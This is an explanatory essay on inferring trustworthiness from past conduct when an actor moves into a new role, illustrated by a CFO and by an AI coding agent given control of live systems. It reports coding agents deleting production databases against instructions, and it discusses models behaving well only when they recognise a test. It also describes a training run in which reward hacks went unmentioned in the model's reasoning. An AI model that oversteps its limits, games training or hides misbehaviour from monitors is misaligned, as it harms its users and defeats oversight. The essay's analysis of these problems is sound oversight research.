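# Judging trustworthiness from track records when an actor moves into a new role

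## What a track record is, and what changes with a new role

Organisations often decide whom to trust with power by looking at how candidates behaved when they had less of it. Boards promote executives who ran a division well, governments move judges from lower courts to higher ones, and software companies let an AI system do unsupervised what it used to do under supervision. They all infer future conduct from past conduct, even though the new role changes the circumstances in which the candidate acts.

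A *track record* is the known history of what an actor did and under what conditions. The conditions matter because they affect what the history is evidence of. Eight years without a false entry in the accounts are good evidence of honesty if the finance staff had chances to falsify them, but much weaker evidence if auditors would have caught any attempt within a month. A *role change* is a move that alters an actor's task, power, stakes, incentives or oversight. *Oversight* is the chance that others notice a breach and can stop, reverse or punish it. A *breach* is a serious abuse of the trust placed in an actor, as opposed to an honest mistake.

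### Two cases

A hypothetical finance director (in American usage, a chief financial officer or CFO) works at a listed manufacturing company. For eight years she has closed the books on time, her forecasts have been close to the results, and the external auditors have found no misstatements. The chief executive is retiring, and the board is considering her for the post.

Her board has to judge her without having seen her do the job, and most boards choosing a chief executive are in the same position. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counted 168 new chief executives in 2025 at the American companies in the S&P 1500 share index. Of these, 140 had never led a public company, and 116 had never been chief executive of a whole company of any kind. Nine percent came from the job of chief financial officer. CFO Brew's *CFO turnover increases but so do promotions to CEO* (2026)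 gives a similar share, 10.3 percent, for 664 large companies. The two sources disagree about whether the share is rising (Spencer Stuart's figure for 2024 was 16 percent), so they support only a rough estimate of one in ten.

The other case uses some technical terms. A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. An *AI agent* is a language model with tools. It can run commands or edit files, read the results, and continue over many steps. An *evaluation* is a test of an AI system, usually before release and under safe conditions. *Deployment* is the use of the system for real work, with real consequences.

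Suppose an AI coding agent passed its evaluations before release, and an online retailer has used it for six months to write changes to the company's software. An engineer reads each change before it takes effect. The engineers have accepted nearly all of them, and none has caused serious trouble. The company is now considering letting the agent run its live systems, the servers and databases that customers depend on, without review. Both jobs count as deployment, so the word alone doesn't show how much the agent's role would change.

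Users already make smaller moves of this kind. According to The Decoder's report on a study by the AI company Anthropic, new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it work without approving individual steps in about 20 percent of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic has also classed 17 percent of Claude Code sessions as operating software, which it counts separately from writing software.

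Agents with such access have already done damage. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder of the small software company PocketOS said that on April 24, 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to a cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that it had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. PocketOS eventually got the data back, according to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, which also warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account. Fortune (2025) described a similar event, in which an agent from Replit reportedly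 wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

### Competence and trustworthiness

Management research offers the most useful vocabulary for describing what a track record is evidence of. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not that party can be monitored or controlled. It traces trust partly to three qualities that people look for in the other party. *Ability* is the set of skills that lets someone have influence within a specific domain. *Benevolence* is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

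A person can have some of these qualities and lack others. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee looking for a mentor. A senior manager may be skilled and honest but have no particular attachment to the employee, who would then be unwise to admit a mistake to him. A kind manager who doesn't understand the company's politics might tell the wrong people about the mistake and damage the employee's career.

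Mayer and colleagues count ability, benevolence and integrity as parts of trustworthiness. For judging a promotion, it helps to call ability "competence" and reserve "trustworthiness" for benevolence and integrity, because the failures are of different kinds. A chief executive who buys the wrong company because she lacks competence hasn't committed a breach of trust, but one who lacks integrity and buys her brother-in-law's company at a price he suggests has.

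Strength in one quality also doesn't necessarily make up for weakness in another. Zheng et al. (2023) argue in *When does competence matter* that competence and character multiply in building trust, whereas most earlier work treated their effects as additive. They suggest the effects looked additive because everyday settings usually guarantee a minimum of character, and people presume that colleagues will keep to professional standards. That presumption is weakest where a new role removes whatever was enforcing the standards.

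Applying this scheme to software takes some care, since Mayer and colleagues wrote about parties whom others perceive as acting with volition. Here it is enough to define each term by behaviour, which requires no view on whether the agent has feelings or intentions. Competence is whether the agent can do the task. Integrity is whether it keeps to its stated limits when a forbidden shortcut would finish the job. Benevolence is whether its behaviour serves the user's interests or some other goal instilled by training. The PocketOS deletion is still hard to classify. If the agent misjudged what the command would destroy, that was incompetence. Running a destructive command against an explicit instruction looks more like a failure of integrity. The published accounts do not establish how much of each was involved.

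A record can be good evidence of competence and poor evidence of trustworthiness. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain why with a theory that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer published in 1979. People assume that a highly competent person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an incompetent person can only perform badly. One real success is therefore strong evidence of competence. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) gives the example of a basketball player: one slam dunk shows that the player can do it, but a miss proves little, since even Michael Jordan missed sometimes. People judge honesty differently. They assume that an honest person never cheats, while a dishonest person cheats or behaves depending on the incentives and the chance of getting caught. One honest act is therefore weak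 evidence of honesty, while one dishonest act is strong evidence of dishonesty.

This theory describes how people judge, and people may judge wrongly. The claim that honest people never cheat is surely too strong. The claim about ability also needs a limit. A single success shows that an actor *can* do something, but not that it will do it ten thousand times without a serious error, as the coding agent must to run a live database.

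Benevolence takes longest to observe. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because third parties can vouch for it, and that benevolence gains weight as the two sides deal with each other directly. A board that promotes its own finance director can draw on years of such dealings, while one that hires a stranger has to rely on references.

Competence has its own weakness as a basis for promotion because it is specific to a domain. Mayer and colleagues give the example of someone whom coworkers trust with technical analysis but who may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. They write that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until one adds "trust them to do what?" Fortune (2023) cites a Spencer Stuart finding that only 8 percent of finance chiefs who became chief executives took their companies into the top quarter for performance.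 That figure measures company results and has no bearing on whether those executives were honest.

### What a new role alters

A role change can alter at least six things, and few moves alter them all equally.

| What can change | Finance director becomes chief executive | Coding agent gets the live systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | From accounts and financing to strategy, people and acquisitions | From writing code to operating servers and databases |
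| Discretion | From advising on large decisions to making them | From proposing changes to carrying them out |
| Size of stakes | From one function to the whole company | From a faulty draft to customers' data and the running service |
| Rewards | Higher pay, more of it dependent on the share price | No new pay or training, but more occasions when a forbidden shortcut would finish the task |
| Oversight | From a chief executive who sees her daily to a board that meets a few times a year | From review before every change to logs that someone may read afterwards |
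| Whether anyone can undo the harm | From accounts the company can restate to takeovers it can hardly reverse | From a change an engineer can reject to a deletion that only a backup can repair |

A change of task mainly makes a track record weaker evidence of competence. New rewards and weaker oversight mainly make it weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because they change what an actor gains from a breach and the risk of getting caught. Greater discretion adds opportunities for both error and abuse. Larger stakes and irreversible harm mainly increase the damage from misjudging an actor. They don't necessarily make anyone behave worse, although a bigger prize can tempt.

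Mayer and colleagues describe circumstances in which people cooperate without trusting each other. An actor may behave well because controls would punish deceit, because nothing important is at stake, or because the actor's own motives happen to match what the other party wants. Any of these could explain a spotless record, and a promotion can remove any of them. Mayer and colleagues also note that a strong control system can keep trust from developing, since observers may credit the controls for the good behaviour. Those observers may well be right, and nobody can tell while the controls remain in place.

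Two finance directors with identical records could both become chief executive and be supervised very differently. In Spencer Stuart's count, eight percent of new chief executives also became chair of the board, which is supposed to supervise them. At about a quarter of the companies, the board instead appointed an executive chair to serve alongside the new chief executive, most often the previous chief executive. As chief executive, the finance director would also probably choose her own successor in the finance post, who would be one of the people best placed to notice a breach.

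A role can also change without anyone deciding to change it. According to techyes, the PocketOS agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and "fixed" it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. The company had not realised the token allowed this. The agent's official job had not changed, but it already had the power to destroy the company's data.

### How much a record should change the odds

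Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the step from evidence to belief. Its most convenient form for this purpose uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 80 percent. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), slightly adapted, with T for "the actor is trustworthy" and E for the record:

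odds of T given E = odds of T × [ P(E if T is true) / P(E if T is false) ]

In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The *prior odds* are the odds before anyone looks at the record, and they usually start from a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome in a group of comparable cases. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the actor is trustworthy, divided by its probability if the actor is not. The *posterior odds* are the odds after taking the record into account. T has to refer to the new role. The claim that the finance director would be an honest chief executive is different from the claim that she is an honest finance director, and the same eight-year record can be strong evidence about one and weak evidence about the other.

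To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the prior odds that an actor is trustworthy are 4 to 1, and the actor spends a year under close oversight. A trustworthy actor has a clean record 99 times in 100 and is falsely accused the other time. An untrustworthy actor knows how closely others are watching and has a clean record 90 times in 100. The likelihood ratio of a clean year is therefore 0.99 divided by 0.90, or 1.1, which raises the odds to 4.4 to 1 and the probability of trustworthiness from 80 percent to 81. The likelihood ratio of a reported breach is 0.01 divided by 0.10, or one tenth, which cuts the odds to 0.4 to 1 and the probability to 29 percent. In this example, people are right to give a breach more weight than a clean record when they judge honesty, because of the oversight and without assuming that honest people never cheat.

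For competence, a success is often stronger evidence than a failure. If competent actors complete a hard task 60 percent of the time and incompetent ones 2 percent, a success multiplies the odds that an actor is competent by 30, while a failure divides them by only about 2.5.

Now suppose the actor had real chances to cheat during that year, and a surprise audit afterwards would have exposed most cheating. Untrustworthy actors might then have a clean year only 40 times in 100. The ratio for a clean year is about 2.5, and the probability that the actor is trustworthy rises to 91 percent, even though the recorded conduct is the same as before.

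When trustworthy and untrustworthy actors are equally likely to produce a clean record, the likelihood ratio is one and the record doesn't change the odds that an actor is trustworthy. This can happen when controls are so tight that nobody could commit a breach, or so loose that nobody would detect one. A longer record doesn't help, because each additional year only multiplies the odds by one again. Even if each clean year has a ratio slightly above one, the ratios can be multiplied together only if each year adds new information. An untrustworthy actor who is waiting for a bigger prize will keep a clean record every year, so many clean years then count for little more than one.

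The rule does not supply the prior odds or the likelihoods, and for trustworthiness people often have to guess at both. It does separate disagreements about the prior odds from disagreements about the likelihoods. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who start from different probabilities can still agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence. Two board members who disagree about how common honest chief executives are could still agree that eight closely audited years should not change either of their views very much.

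Part of the coding agent's record comes from evaluations, where the ratio depends on *evaluation awareness*, an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If an agent that would misuse live access recognises tests and behaves well in them, it passes as often as an agent that would not misuse it, so a pass is no evidence either way. Experiments are needed to find out how far current systems do this. The six months of reviewed coding are less exposed to this problem because the work was real. But an engineer reviewed every change before it reached the live systems, so an untrustworthy agent would have had few chances to do much damage.

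## Establishing what the record contains and how much it can show

The evidence of trustworthiness in a clean record is better measured by the number of times the actor could have committed a breach and had some reason to than by years of service. Time in which nothing tempted the actor adds almost no evidence.

The finance director has closed the books for 32 quarters over eight years. In most of them, the company probably did about as well as investors expected, and she had nothing to gain from false figures. Suppose the audit committee reviews all 32 and finds 11 in which results were about to fall short, her bonus depended on those results, and the accounts included an estimate (for bad debts, say) that she could have skewed. Those 11 quarters are the part of her record that bears on honesty, though the other 21 are still evidence that she can close the books on time.

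The coding agent may have written 4,000 changes in six months, and in most of them the permitted way to finish was also the easiest. The engineers would have to search the logs for tasks in which a forbidden shortcut would have helped, such as weakening an automated test that the agent's code kept failing, or using a password someone had left in a file. The PocketOS agent was in this position when it deleted the database, since its credentials were mismatched and it had found an access token. Suppose the engineers find 300 such tasks and know of no case in which their own agent took the shortcut.

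What counts as tempting is a matter of judgement, and someone who wants the promotion to go through can stretch the definition. Writing down the criteria before looking at what the actor did helps prevent this.

### From a clean count to a breach rate

Let p be the chance of a breach on any one occasion. Assume for now that p is the same every time, that the occasions are independent, and that someone would notice every breach. The chance of n clean occasions in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

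(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the agent's 300 clean occasions, the bound is 1 percent. A breach rate above 1 percent would have produced at least one breach more than 95 percent of the time, though the true rate may well be zero.

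The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, estimates the chance of a breach on the next occasion. It starts by treating every value of p, the chance of a breach on any one occasion, as equally likely from 0 to 1. After n clean occasions, the average value of p is 1/(n + 2), which is the estimated chance of a breach on the next one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use the corresponding formula for another success, (n + 1)/(n + 2), to ask how far to trust a software development method that has always worked. After eight successful projects out of eight, the chance that the ninth fails is still one in ten.

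| Clean occasions | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Rule of succession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 24% | 27% | 7.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.03% |

With more than a few dozen occasions, the rule of succession gives a failure rate about a third as high as the rule of three does, because it gives an average and the rule of three gives an upper bound, which is close to a worst case. The average is the better guide to expected losses. The bound shows how bad the actor could be without the record being surprising, and for the finance director's 11 quarters it is 24 percent.

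Laplace's starting point is strange for judging honesty, because it implies even odds of a breach on the first occasion, before there is any evidence. Surely few finance directors falsify the accounts on half the occasions when they could. A base rate from comparable cases would be a more sensible starting point.

Even a low breach rate also makes a breach likely over enough occasions. Under Laplace's assumption, after n clean occasions, the chance that the next m are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean occasions, the chance that the next 300 are all clean is about one half. If the live systems present the agent with 3,000 such occasions, the chance of no breach is 9 percent.

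One known breach in 300 occasions raises the 95 percent upper bound on the breach rate only from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. That calculation assumes that breaches happen by chance at a constant rate, but a breach may also be evidence of what kind of actor this is. Financial advisers with past misconduct, for instance, are more likely than their colleagues to commit misconduct in the future.

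### Breaches that nobody notices

The 1 percent bound assumes that someone notices every breach. If d is the chance that a breach gets onto the record, recorded breaches occur at a rate of p × d. The rule of three then applies to that product, so the bound on p becomes 3/(n × d). If the engineers would notice only one breach in five, the agent's 300 clean occasions count as 60, and the bound rises to 5 percent.

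The loss is even larger when measured by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a trustworthy agent never takes the shortcut and an untrustworthy one takes it 2 percent of the time. With perfect detection, the untrustworthy agent would get through 300 occasions without a recorded breach about once in 430 attempts, so the likelihood ratio is about 430. If only one breach in five is noticed, it would get through three times in ten, and the ratio is 3.3. Prior odds of 4 to 1 that the agent is trustworthy would then rise only to about 13 to 1.

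A board could plausibly hear of only one breach in five, because colleagues have to notice a breach, record it and pass it on first. If they notice half of all breaches, record 80 percent of those, and pass on half of what they record, the board learns of 20 percent. Companies sometimes let an employee resign quietly, and then the next employer may never learn of a breach, even one that everyone in the department knew about.

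For software, the company can measure d by planting breaches. It could slip 50 weakened tests into the changes awaiting review and count how many the engineers catch. If they catch 10, the best estimate of d is 20 percent, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percent. The bound on the agent's breach rate would then be between 3 and 9 percent. It could be higher, because planted breaches may be easier to spot than real ones.

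An average detection rate can hide a low rate on the occasions that matter most. Suppose auditors check 60 of 300 transactions and would catch 80 percent of the breaches among them, but only 5 percent of breaches in the other 240 would be discovered. The average is again one in five. But an actor who knows which transactions the auditors check would cheat on the others. Those 240 count as only 12 occasions, so the bound on cheating there is about 25 percent.

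Even with a second reviewer, most breaches can go undetected. Two reviewers who each miss 80 percent of breaches would together miss 64 percent if their misses were independent. They probably miss more than that, because a breach that gets past one reviewer is probably well hidden, which makes the other more likely to miss it too. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same problem in systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, so that one version can work when another fails. An input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

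The value of d can also fall over time, and then a record may improve while conduct does not. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a training run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Google checked this run for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Over the run, mentions of such hacks in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

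Google also reports that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. If those features track the hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run there were 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. The run where mentions declined was small and not part of any released model, so it is poor evidence of how often this happens in products. The decline also does not require a model that intends to conceal anything, because training acted on the written reasoning, where the mentions became rarer.

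### Occasions that are not independent or not alike

The rule of three assumes that the 300 occasions are independent. Suppose the agent's 300 tasks came from ten projects with 30 tasks each, and that each project's instructions and existing code largely determine how the agent behaves in it. If they determine its behavior completely, the engineers have only ten observations, and the exact bound is 26 percent. If they determine it partly, the engineers can use an approximate correction from survey statistics, which divides the count by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the correlation within it. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective count from 300 to about 77 and raises the bound to nearly 4 percent.

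The entries in a person's track record can be just as dependent on one another. If a finance director decided long ago never to falsify the figures, each honest quarter since then mostly reflects that one decision. The same is true of a director who reports honestly while waiting for a bigger chance to gain by cheating.

The 1 percent bound also depends on the mix of tasks in the record. In 297 of the agent's 300 tasks, the shortcut might have saved a few minutes, while in the other three it was the only way to finish. If most tasks on the live systems are of the second kind, the engineers have only three relevant observations, and the bound is 63 percent.

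Littlewood and Strigini argue that ordinary software is reliable only relative to a particular environment. The same operating system may run well at one site and badly at another. Engineers can test a bridge with loads heavier than any it will carry in use, then count on it under normal loads. Software can't be tested this way, because its failures come from odd combinations of events and nobody knows how to compare the "stress" of different environments. Temptation also seems hard to compare across roles, because although we can easily measure a bigger bonus, we can't easily measure how a chief executive's isolation affects her honesty.

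### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

For some systems, a bound of 1 percent or even 0.01 percent is useless. An often quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

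Suppose an observer tests a system for a time t₀ and sees no failures. If failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate, the chance that the system survives a further time t is t₀/(t + t₀). When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, the continuous counterpart of the even odds on another 300 occasions. Even odds of running for a billion hours without failure would therefore require a clean test of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

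An observer who starts with more optimistic beliefs needs less testing, but the conclusion then comes mostly from those beliefs rather than from the test. In one example, an observer wants even odds of a million hours without failure but will test for only a thousand hours. That observer must essentially believe in those odds before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults during testing does not close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a command and control system, in which programmers repaired the software after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first and get fixed first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, and in some large systems about a third of all faults caused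 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures could rule that out. An AI developer who updates a model to correct one bad behaviour faces the same difficulty, because the existing record is of the earlier version.

They then consider other kinds of evidence, including the developers' past successes and mathematical proofs about the program. A proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, but in their view not nearly enough to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

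*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisits the same two researchers' earlier work and reports that its basic message still held, though the practical limits had moved. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate far more testing than was practical around 1990. More of the doubt is then about whether the simulation behaves like the real surroundings and whether the checking program would recognise a failure. In the terms used above, n has become easy to increase, and d is now the main limit. AI developers who look for rare failures in simulated deployments can likewise run many more tests, but they face the same doubts about those tests.

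The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading of their work that this limit is a fixed figure, such as one in 10,000. Some engineers conclude from the limits on testing that probabilities have no place in judging design faults and that certifiers should simply demand better practices. Others cite the same limits to defend certifying aircraft software without any numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the two camps disagree about which practices would lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a question about probabilities. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical grade of software, while noting that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate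 that way.

The most promising extension in the 2011 article is the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no fault at all. Applied to conduct, this is the chance that an actor would never commit a certain breach. Suppose an observer gives even odds that an agent never takes forbidden shortcuts and, if it does take them, treats every rate as equally likely. After 300 clean occasions with perfect detection, the probability that it never takes them rises to 99.7 percent. But this result depends heavily on how often an agent that does take shortcuts is assumed to take them. If the assumed rate is once in a thousand occasions, the same record raises the probability only from 50 to 57 percent. People who disagree about whether a long clean record is convincing may therefore agree on every fact in it, and differ only over how often they expect an untrustworthy actor to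 commit a breach.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about accidental faults, which don't depend on who is watching or how much there is to gain. Breaches of trust can depend on both, so a track record probably shows less about them than Littlewood and Strigini's limits allow.

### The dispute over Sam Altman's record

People often disagree about which events in a senior executive's record were breaches. The record of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, is a prominent example. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed him, stating that he had been "not consistently candid" with it, but he returned as chief executive within days.

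The dismissal and the board's statement are public, but the statement gave no examples. A committee of the reconstituted board then had the law firm WilmerHale review the episode. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024, but not the underlying evidence. According to the summary, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board rather than to concerns about product safety or the company's finances.

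In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation by the reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman and repeatedly to Altman himself. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that their evidence includes memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, which the reporters describe as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some board members took the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role. The memos show what their writers alleged at the time, but they don't by themselves establish that the events happened as described.

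Much of the rest is testimony. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said most of their sources felt they could not rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. Some alleged that he had concealed financial interests, or had deceived board members and executives about the safety testing a product required. Others alleged that OpenAI's leaders had considered a plan to sell advanced AI to the highest bidder among rival countries. Both reporters said they had found no single "smoking gun". NonZero Newsletter notes that many of the statements in the article were anonymous.

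OpenAI replied that the plan involving other countries was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, and it never came to anything. Asked about a claim to have been a champion table tennis player, Altman said it was probably a joke. According to Farrow, he also acknowledged some past problems of this kind, connected them with a wish to please people, and said he had changed. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that after the profile appeared and someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, he published a statement calling the profile "incendiary". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* reports that he admitted past mistakes in the same post.

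His critics can make a strong case. If an executive tells different people incompatible things, each person hears only one version, so d is low and the known cases would be a fraction of the total. People in different positions also described similar behaviour, and some put it in writing before the dispute became public.

Altman's defenders can point out that a law firm with access to the company's documents did not find conduct that required his removal, and that two reporters with more than a hundred sources found no decisive event. A chief executive has thousands of conversations a year, some of which people will misremember or misinterpret, and nobody has counted the ones in which he was straightforward. The witnesses also may not be independent, since many worked together and could have discussed the same incidents, and Sutskever and Amodei both later founded rival companies.

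If a hundred people witnessed the same five incidents, the record still covers only five incidents, so a fair count would start from a list of separate incidents, with the documents and first-hand accounts for each. The allegation about safety testing may be among the easier ones to check, since there could be written records of both the testing requirement and what Altman told the board about it.

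## Choosing which past cases to compare with

People who agree on the list of incidents can still disagree about the prior odds, because the base rate depends on the *reference class*, the group of past cases they choose to count. The finance director belongs to many such groups. She would be a first-time chief executive, an insider, a former finance chief and the head of a manufacturer, and breaches may be more common in some of these groups than in others.

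Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1 percent of one group, 5 percent of another and 20 percent of a third went on to commit a breach. The prior odds that she won't commit one are 99, 19 or 4 to 1, depending on the group she is compared with. A record with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, like the year that ended in a surprise audit, leaves a 0.4, 2.1 or 9.1 percent chance of a breach. The choice of group can change the estimated chance more than twentyfold, while the record changes it by a factor of 2.5 at most.

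### Why probability theory does not pick the class

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every person has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Venn's example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Figures for tuberculosis patients give a lower chance than figures for fifty-year-old Englishmen.

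In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but he conceded that this doesn't always identify a single class. A board might have good figures for insiders and for former finance chiefs, but too few cases of people who are both. If 2 percent of insiders and 6 percent of former finance chiefs commit breaches, the rate for the small group who are both could be almost anything.

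Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within a class. Alan Hájek's 2007 paper *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that the other main interpretations of probability face it as well. Someone who regards probabilities as degrees of belief can simply state a number, but the number is no guide to action if nothing constrains it, and if known frequencies should constrain it, someone has to say which ones. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise identifies the real difficulty as deciding which objective considerations ought to shape a belief.

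Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. "The chance of a breach, given that she is an insider" and "the chance of a breach, given that she ran finance" can then both be correct. That removes the paradox, but the board still has to decide which one to act on.

Choosing which past cases to compare with is less of a problem for organisations that make many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone predicting many individual cases at once, although they can't solve it for a single individual. A bank that vets 5,000 traders can check its predictions against outcomes for new hires, for traders from rival banks and for each office, then correct the predictions that were inaccurate. A board that picks a chief executive every six or seven years gets almost no such feedback.

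### The outside view and its critics

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who forecast from the details of a case neglect how similar cases, its reference class, turned out. Kahneman later called a forecast from the details the *inside view* and a forecast from the reference class the *outside view*. He had learned the difference while working with a team on a textbook for Israeli schools. The members estimated they would need one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's, and the book ended up taking eight years.

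A board that has worked with a finance director for eight years could easily make the same mistake. It has plenty of vivid detail about her and little reason to think about other finance directors who once looked just as good. Kahneman and Tversky recommend starting from the class average and moving away from it only as far as the details of the case predict the outcome. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio determines how far to move.

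But most of the evidence for the outside view concerns budgets and schedules, where everyone eventually learns the outcome. Breaches often stay hidden, so a base rate for them is probably too low even before anyone adjusts it.

Critics also object that people choose the reference class that suits their conclusion. A board member who favors the promotion can cite insiders with clean audits, and one who opposes it can cite chief executives whose pay depends on the share price. Some forecasters call this exchange "reference class tennis". A base rate picked this way may do more harm than a plain opinion, because it looks like data.

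The board can guard against this by writing down its classes, with reasons, before anyone looks up a rate. This protection is incomplete because experienced directors already have some idea which groups had the scandals. The board can also use several classes and report the whole range instead of an average. If five reasonable classes all give between 1 and 3 percent, the choice hardly matters. If they range from 1 to 20 percent, the base rate is uncertain by a factor of 20, and the board should ask whether it would make the same decision at 1 percent as at 20.

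### Few close cases or many distant ones

Suppose a board has data on 2,000 past appointments, and 60 of them (3 percent) led to a breach. Only 50 closely resemble the finance director's appointment, and 3 of those (6 percent) led to a breach. The 50 are more relevant, but three breaches could easily be bad luck. If the true rate were 3 percent, 50 appointments would still produce three or more breaches about 19 percent of the time.

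A weighted average uses both figures:

estimate = w × narrow rate + (1 − w) × broad rate, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class, and k is the number at which the two rates count equally. Insurance actuaries use weights of this form under the name "credibility". The right k depends on how much narrow classes really differ from one another. If m is the broad rate and s is the standard deviation of the true rates across narrow classes, then

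k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

With m at 3 percent and s at 2 percentage points, k is about 72.

| Close cases | Breaches among them | Narrow rate | Weight w | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.06 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.06 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 3 | 6% | 0.41 | 4.2% |
| 200 | 12 | 6% | 0.74 | 5.2% |

With five close cases, one scandal raises the narrow rate from 0 to 20 percent but raises the estimate only from 2.8 to 4.1 percent. The smaller change allows for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

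The weak point is s, which the board can estimate only with data on many narrow classes. If the classes differ by only 1 percentage point, k rises to 290 and the 50 close cases raise the estimate only to 3.4 percent. Two directors who disagree about how unusual former finance chiefs are could express that disagreement as different values of s.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts choose between classes by a fixed statistical test, which a University of Kent blog recommends for its consistency. The test, Akaike's information criterion, rewards a model for fitting past cases and penalises it for each extra number it uses. Giving the 50 close cases their own rate adds one number. With 3 breaches among them, the gain in fit is smaller than the penalty, so the board would use 3 percent. With 4 breaches, the gain is larger than the penalty, and the board would use 8 percent.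 The same extra breach moves the weighted average only from 4.2 to 5.0 percent. A court may need a rule that picks one class, but a board doesn't, and the average seems safer when a single case could have gone the other way.

### Chief executives who leave over misconduct

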